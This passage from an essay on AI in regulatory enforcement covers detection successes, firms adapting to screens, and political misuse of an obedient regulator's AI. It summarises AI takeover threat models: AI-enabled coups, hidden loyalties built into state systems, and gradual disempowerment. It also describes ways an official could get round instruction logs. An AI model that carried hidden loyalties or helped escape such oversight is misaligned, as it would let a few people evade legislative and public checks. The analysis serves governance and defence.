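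This account relies largely on unnamed sources, and an AI alert was only one factor behind the case. The investigation was still under way, so the six days show how quickly SEBI can act but not whether it was right. The same caution applies to its earlier case against the trading firm Jane Street, which denies SEBI's July 2025 accusation that it manipulated a share index.

SEBI's in-house system, Sudarshan, dates from 2021, and early versions struggled with language models that made things up. A shortage of specialised chips still limits how far SEBI can expand it. The regulator also searches social media for suspicious stock tips, so people who control fake accounts could feed its models misleading data. Officials review the system's output before acting on it.

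British regulators have announced more AI tools than they have evaluated. The FCA, which intends to become an "agentic regulator", has said its planned agent for wholesale markets will draw on a billion rows of data a day. According to National Law Review, the Competition and Markets Authority already has a Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool, which scans public tenders for patterns that may indicate a cartel. It also runs an "Internet Lab" that simulates a customer's journey through a website and saves the evidence. Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026) describes a plan to search waste companies' returns for anomalies and use economic data to spot operators at risk of insolvency, who might abandon their waste. These are sensible uses of AI, but these descriptions do not show how many violations the tools find.

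The IRS has used AI to help select much richer targets. In September 2023 it announced AI-assisted audit selections of 75 of the largest American partnerships, which had more than $10 billion in assets each on average. It had good reason to change its methods, because the Government Accountability Office had reported that summer that the IRS audited fewer than 0.5% of large partnerships and that more than 80% of those audits ended with no change to the tax return.

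A high rate of fruitless audits can mean that officials chose the wrong partnerships, which better selection would fix. It can also mean that auditors could not follow the money through layers of ownership and need more skill and time. The staff cuts of 2025 probably left the IRS with less of both. Software can rank every partnership in the country overnight, but auditing one with $10 billion in assets still takes specialists a long time.

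### What the successes have in common

Value added tax shows why data matter so much. A business can reclaim the tax on its purchases, so the buyer and the seller both report the same sale. The International Growth Centre's *Where's value?* describes a reform in which a tax authority compared the two reports and automatically notified both firms if they differed. This required the buyer's record of the sale, but no advanced AI. Tax from large wholesalers rose significantly because they mostly sell to other registered businesses. The effect on retailers was smaller because ordinary shoppers do not file returns.

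SEBI has a similar advantage. Exchanges record every trade in a standard form, whether or not anyone suspects the trader. SEBI can compare millions of similar transactions, and it can ban a firm or impound money before a final judgment. The EPA's model also drew on records that companies had to file, and an inspector who visits a waste site can often see whether it breaks the rules. The Indian tax department had plenty of data too but failed to turn accurate warnings into cancelled registrations.

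These cases suggest that machine detection works best when firms make many similar transactions and must supply data continuously, the rule is clear, and the regulator can act quickly on what it finds. The evidence is thin because there are few cases and because agencies that let researchers test their work may be better run than most.

Merrow's false budgeting fee fits these conditions fairly well, because Merrow makes thousands of similar loans and the fee plainly breaks the cap. If lenders had to file the details of every loan, and the regulator could compare them with a sample of borrowers' bank statements, a fairly simple model might find the pattern. The membership scheme fits less well, because officials would first have to decide whether it breaks the rule.

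Machine detection is often least suited to the largest companies. A multinational's transfer prices and a developer's internal use of an unreleased model leave outsiders few comparable records to check. The field evidence is therefore strongest for routine conduct by many similar firms, and much weaker for the few firms whose AI gives regulators the most reason to worry.

### Whether firms adapt

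None of the simulations could measure how firms would adapt, because the firms had filed their records before the researchers built the models. Battaglini and colleagues argue that adaptation would matter little at first, because taxpayers cannot see how the authority selects audits. They would need a long time to learn the new method, and the authority could keep updating it. If evaders realised that they faced more audits, they might evade less, which would make the benefits larger than estimated. Slow learning is plausible for a shopkeeper, but a large accounting firm could learn much faster by giving its AI the audit histories of thousands of clients and asking which features attracted an audit.

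The economists Kawai and Nakabayashi measured adaptation directly in a study of bid-rigging, a type of cartel in which companies that should compete for a contract agree in advance who will win, and the others submit bids designed to lose. Statistical tests can detect patterns that genuine competitors would be unlikely to produce. For example, losers who always bid well above the chosen winner leave a suspicious gap above the winning price.

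Kawai and Nakabayashi told some firms about their test and compared those firms' later bids with a control group's. The informed firms changed how they bid, and the test no longer detected collusion, but other evidence suggested they were still colluding and had learned to conceal it. They did this without help from highly capable AI. The British competition authority's tool may have the same weakness if cartels find out which patterns it looks for, so its results could get worse just as officials are becoming confident in it.

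Firms can also learn from the inspections themselves. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the government to send inspectors to randomly chosen markets, varying how often they visited and whether their schedule was predictable. They also sent surveyors posing as shoppers to ask for hake. The inspections reduced illegal sales, but predictable visits became less effective as vendors moved their sales to other days. Some vendors took the fish off display and sold it to customers who asked.

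Frequent inspections worked less well than occasional ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which vendors learn from each visit how to avoid a fine. Suppose a vendor earns $20 a day from illegal fish, the fine is $100, and an inspector comes on 30% of days. Selling openly costs $30 a day in expected fines, so she stops. After enough visits, she notices that inspectors rarely open the coolers at the back of the stall. If hiding the fish there costs $2 a day and halves her chance of a fine, her expected costs fall to $17 a day, and she starts selling again.

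This qualifies the earlier result from inspection games that checking every period leaves a firm no safe moment to cheat. In those games, an inspection always reveals the violation. Chilean inspectors could miss a hidden fish, just as a regulator's AI can miss a well-disguised fee. If the regulator contacted Merrow every time its AI flagged a loan, Merrow would soon learn which disguises failed. The regulator could wait and challenge many loans at once, but borrowers would keep paying the fee in the meantime.

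When a tax authority gets better data on one part of a business, firms may also start cheating on another. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite research from Ecuador, where the tax authority got better data on firms' revenues. Firms then reported higher revenues but also higher costs, so their tax bills stayed about the same. Audits may counter this for a while. Spinelli, Berta and Santoro (2025), in *Which tax audits should be increased?*, found that Italian taxpayers reported more accurately in the short run after an audit, almost entirely because they claimed lower costs.

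Detection can still work when firms adapt to it. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (2022), Ortner, Chassang and colleagues analyse cartels that know how a regulator's test works and adjust their bids to pass it. They study "safe" tests, which honest competitors will almost certainly pass given enough data, whatever the market conditions. They prove that such tests do not harm competitive markets or make new forms of collusion possible. In some settings, the tests make collusion impossible to sustain. Less careful tests could backfire. Ortner and colleagues noted in a 2021 draft that a cartel might use the regulator's screening to keep its own members in line.

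Suppose, in a version for lenders, that honest lenders never sell a budgeting service to more than 5% of their borrowers, and the regulator announces that it will investigate any lender above that level. Merrow makes 10,000 loans a month and had been adding the false £90 fee to all of them, which brought in £900,000 a month. It can pass the test by adding the fee to only 500 loans. Its income from the fee drops to £45,000 a month, and the test will not detect any of it.

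## Who directs the regulator's AI

A regulator that wants to catch Merrow can change its test once Merrow learns to pass it. The eighth premise of the reply is that whoever commands the regulator's AI wants to catch Merrow and uses the system to serve the public. That AI is as obedient as Merrow's, so an official can tell it not to look for a fee that Merrow's owner has told Merrow's AI to hide.

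### Three failures with equal tools

Suppose the federal agency that oversees Merrow has the same model, as much computing power and all the records it needs. It may still lack the will to enforce the rules. Its AI alerts staff whenever a lender seems to have overcharged borrowers by more than $50 each. The president has promised voters easy credit and asks the head of the agency to leave lenders alone until the election, so she raises the threshold to $100. The AI then identifies 2,000 false $90 fees at Merrow and sends no alert. The new threshold applies to every lender and looks like an ordinary decision about priorities, which American courts rarely review.

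In selective enforcement, by contrast, the agency pursues some violators and spares others for reasons unrelated to the violation. Suppose ten lenders each take $540,000 a year from a false fee, the fine is $2 million, and the agency has staff for three cases a year, all of which it wins. If it chose the three at random, each lender would expect to pay $600,000, enough to deter all ten. Instead, the head of the agency tells the AI to leave out four lenders whose owners support the president. The other six now face a 50% chance of a fine and stop charging the fee, while the four supporters continue. Every case the agency brings is sound, but a lender can now avoid the fine by making a political donation instead of ending the fee, and any donation below $540,000 costs less than ending it.

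An agency can also use its powers against people who have broken no rule. Suppose the agency's AI reads borrowers' bank statements to check fees. An official tells it to list everyone who has given money to an opposition party, then asks lenders to refuse them credit. A lender such as Merrow could fight this in court with AI as good as the agency's, but it needs to keep its licence and would lose little by complying. If Merrow complies, its equally capable AI does not protect the borrowers.

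### States that become too weak or too strong

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, treat such failures as two ways of leaving the "narrow corridor" in which free societies survive. In this corridor, an idea they borrow, the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. AGI could push a country out of the corridor if companies and individuals used it to make their affairs too complicated for officials to follow, or if the state used it to watch and control everyone. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, applies this to the pace of adoption, arguing that bad actors will outmanoeuvre governments that move too slowly, while governments that move too fast with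 too few safeguards risk building a surveillance state.

The reply to obedient AI focuses on the first danger, and some of its remedies increase the second. Bullock and colleagues describe a "legibility arms race" between those who want to make society easier for the state to understand and those who use AI to stay opaque. A regulator that wins this race against Merrow also learns more about Merrow's borrowers.

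Cheaper monitoring could also lead to what the same paper calls "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes minor breaches that it used to overlook. The paper's example is a 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, which could roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same illegally, and police can choose to ignore it. Once software did the driving, regulators could see every rolling stop and demanded full compliance. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, because strict automated enforcement might force legislators to fix laws that work only because officials apply them leniently.

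Until legislators do that, perfect detection makes selective enforcement easier. Suppose an agency used to know of technical breaches at five lenders out of 100, and its AI now finds at least one breach at 95 of them. An official who wants to pursue a particular lender will nearly always have a lawful reason to do so.

Human staff currently make such orders harder to carry out. The Institute for Law & AI's essay on approving government AI points out that soldiers and civil servants have values of their own, must obey the law, and lack many of the president's legal protections. An obedient AI would not fear prosecution or worry about its reputation. If 50 investigators knew about the order to spare four lenders, and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 92%. If AI did the work and only two people knew, the chance would fall to about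 10%. Real employees' decisions are not independent, because they may share the same fears. The Robodebt scheme also shows that a department can raise a legal problem and still go ahead.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends this argument from civil servants to all citizens. States have depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, which gave governments a reason to educate them and extend their rights. The paper suggests this dependence may matter even more than elections. If AI did most of the work and a few AI companies paid most of the tax, a government would have less reason to side with Merrow's borrowers and more reason to protect the companies.

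Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought. They argue that AI could let a small group seize power because it removes the need for many people to cooperate. Leaders could replace staff with AI loyal to them personally, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Although a credit regulator has no soldiers, financial authorities can have accounts frozen and businesses closed, which would help someone trying to silence opponents.

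These works all reason mostly from theory and history about AI more capable than what agencies use now. They make a good case that obedient AI is dangerous in government, but they cannot show how likely a takeover is. Selective enforcement is possible with much less capable AI, and officials practised it long before they had AI.

### A commission the president can dismiss

American law has recently made it easier for one person to direct many regulators. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the two were told only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's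 priorities". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners.

The dismissals left two members, both Republicans, on a commission designed for five members from both parties. The dissent lists other agencies whose leaders may have lost their protection from dismissal, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The Court appears to have left open the possibility of an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank.

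The majority's case rests on accountability. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* quotes the Court's reasoning that officials who use the president's power answer to him only if he can remove them, and that he answers to the people. This is a serious argument, because an independent commissioner could also misdirect the agency's AI, and voters could not remove her. Caputo agrees with the Court that accountability has eroded, but thinks its remedy weakens expert government just when advanced AI requires more of it.

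Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling turns the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) reports. Both sides' arguments apply to the agency that raised its alert limit to $100. Voters would know whom to blame for ignoring Merrow, but only if they learned that the agency had ignored it. A commissioner from another party could have read the file and published a dissent, which is less likely when all the commissioners belong to the president's party.

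Some civil servants are also losing protection. Caputo notes that a February 2026 rule, put into effect by an executive order in June, lets the government dismiss some career officials at will and removes their right to appeal. An investigator in one of these posts would now take a greater risk by objecting to an instruction.

The FTC's behaviour since the ruling shows that a regulator under presidential control can still act. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. This is some evidence that the commission is willing to examine powerful companies, but much weaker evidence about whether its enforcement will be even-handed. An investigation of the whole industry is less suspicious than one aimed only at Anthropic, which was in court against the same administration. The better test is whether the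 commission treats similar conduct alike when it decides which companies to charge and which cases to settle or drop.

The White House accord that six AI companies signed that month leaves still more to the executive's discretion. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, the Associated Press reported. If an auditor found that two companies had ignored their own controls, the accord would not require any regulator to act, so the administration could press one company and leave the other alone without breaking any rule.

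### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Making the agency's AI less obedient is one way to restrain whoever commands it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents to refuse orders to break the law, and that the law require this in some settings, particularly government. This would restore part of the check that civil servants provide. For example, the AI might refuse to list borrowers who support the opposition, because privacy law and the Constitution limit what the government may do with such information.

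It would help less with the other two failures. Raising the alert limit to $100 is probably lawful whatever the motive. An order to spare the president's supporters is easier to challenge, but the official can disguise it. If the four favoured lenders all have fewer than 20,000 customers, she can tell the AI to focus on lenders with more than 20,000. The AI would then have to infer an improper motive from an instruction that looks reasonable.

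The Institute for Law & AI, whose essay builds on this proposal, accepts the limitation. The law will always have gaps that clever AI can find, and a system that only follows the law may use them, because exploiting a loophole is legal by definition. The government can therefore exploit gaps in the rules that bind it, as Merrow does with the cap on loan charges. The essay also argues that good judgement matters in doubtful cases, but that legislators cannot define it in advance. They can, however, examine a particular system, much as senators question a nominee for high office.

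This is why Congress would have to approve specific AI systems for high-risk government work. According to the essay, if one system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as who runs the department.

1. Congress bans AI from chosen areas, such as prosecution and domestic intelligence, but permits testing and some narrow, less risky systems.
2. The executive develops a system and submits a technical description, test results and safeguards, with a list of who may use it and for what.
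3. Congress negotiates changes and votes on an ordinary bill to allow that system. It can add an expiry date, require regular reports, and make the approval lapse if officials break the conditions.
4. Federal employees who deliberately use an unapproved system face civil and criminal penalties, as do suppliers who deliberately help them.

A divided Congress may approve nothing, which would lengthen the adoption lag. The essay concedes that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, but argues that automating the executive without closer oversight is more dangerous. It proposes a new research office for Congress, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. On the other hand, a Congress controlled by the president's party might approve whatever he requests. The scheme is a better safeguard against abuse of the state's coercive powers than against an agency that ignores a lender.

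### Other enforcers

If a federal agency will not act, state attorneys general can sue companies under state law, foreign regulators can act in their own markets, and borrowers can bring their own suits. These enforcers help much more if they can get the evidence themselves. Suppose three of them each have an independent 30% chance of pursuing Merrow. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But if only the federal agency holds the loan files, and each of the three therefore has a 5% chance, that chance falls to about 14%.

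Foreign regulators cannot do much for Merrow's American borrowers. They have more influence over AI developers, which sell the same models in many countries and face European fines based on worldwide turnover. State laws such as Illinois's audit requirement can also remain in force when the federal government loses interest, unless Congress overrides them.

Private suits do not depend on an official's willingness to act. AI makes it cheaper to find 2,000 borrowers who were charged the same $90 fee and prepare a joint claim. But the claim would total only $180,000, and a loan contract may bar group claims, as American law often allows. Private suits can also restrain the state, as when Deanna Amato's case helped end Robodebt.

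Each additional enforcer is another body that somebody could misuse. If each of four authorities had an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wanted to harass a rival, the chance that at least one did would be about 34%. Having several enforcers therefore protects best against inaction, but protection against abuse requires bodies that can stop an enforcer, such as courts and legislatures.

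### Courts, legislatures and logs

Caputo suggests that courts and Congress could use AI to check an agency's reasoning as well as its procedure. A recent revision of an American air pollution standard changed one number, but took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation. A judge cannot read all of that, but an AI system can search the comments for objections the agency never answered.

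This works when an agency has made a decision and left a record. An agency that never opens a case against Merrow may leave nothing to examine. Congress could fill that gap by requiring agencies to log every instruction officials give to enforcement AI and every alert, including those no one pursued. The head of the agency has to tell the system to raise its limit or leave out four lenders, just as Merrow's owner has to put the order for a false fee into words. The log would show the date of the change and the 2,000 fees it excluded.

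Logs can also reveal favouritism that isn't visible in any single instruction. Suppose ten lenders have committed equally serious violations, and four of them are supporters of the president. If the agency picks three of the ten at random, it will miss all four supporters one time in six, so one year with that result proves little. With similar groups of lenders, random selection would produce that result three years in a row only one time in 216. An outsider who saw only the cases the agency brought could not make this calculation, because those cases would not include the lenders it spared.

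An official could evade the log by giving the order to a trusted employee, who then enters a harmless-sounding rule, or by running an open-weight model on a private computer. If the log were published, a lender could read the $100 limit and would set its fee at $99. Agencies could instead send a sealed copy each day to an office that works for Congress, so that nobody in the executive branch could alter it later. If only the president's allies in Congress could open that copy, they might not want to. The minority party's staff would have a reason to look for the missing alerts about Merrow, and could give what they found to a state attorney general or the borrowers' lawyers.
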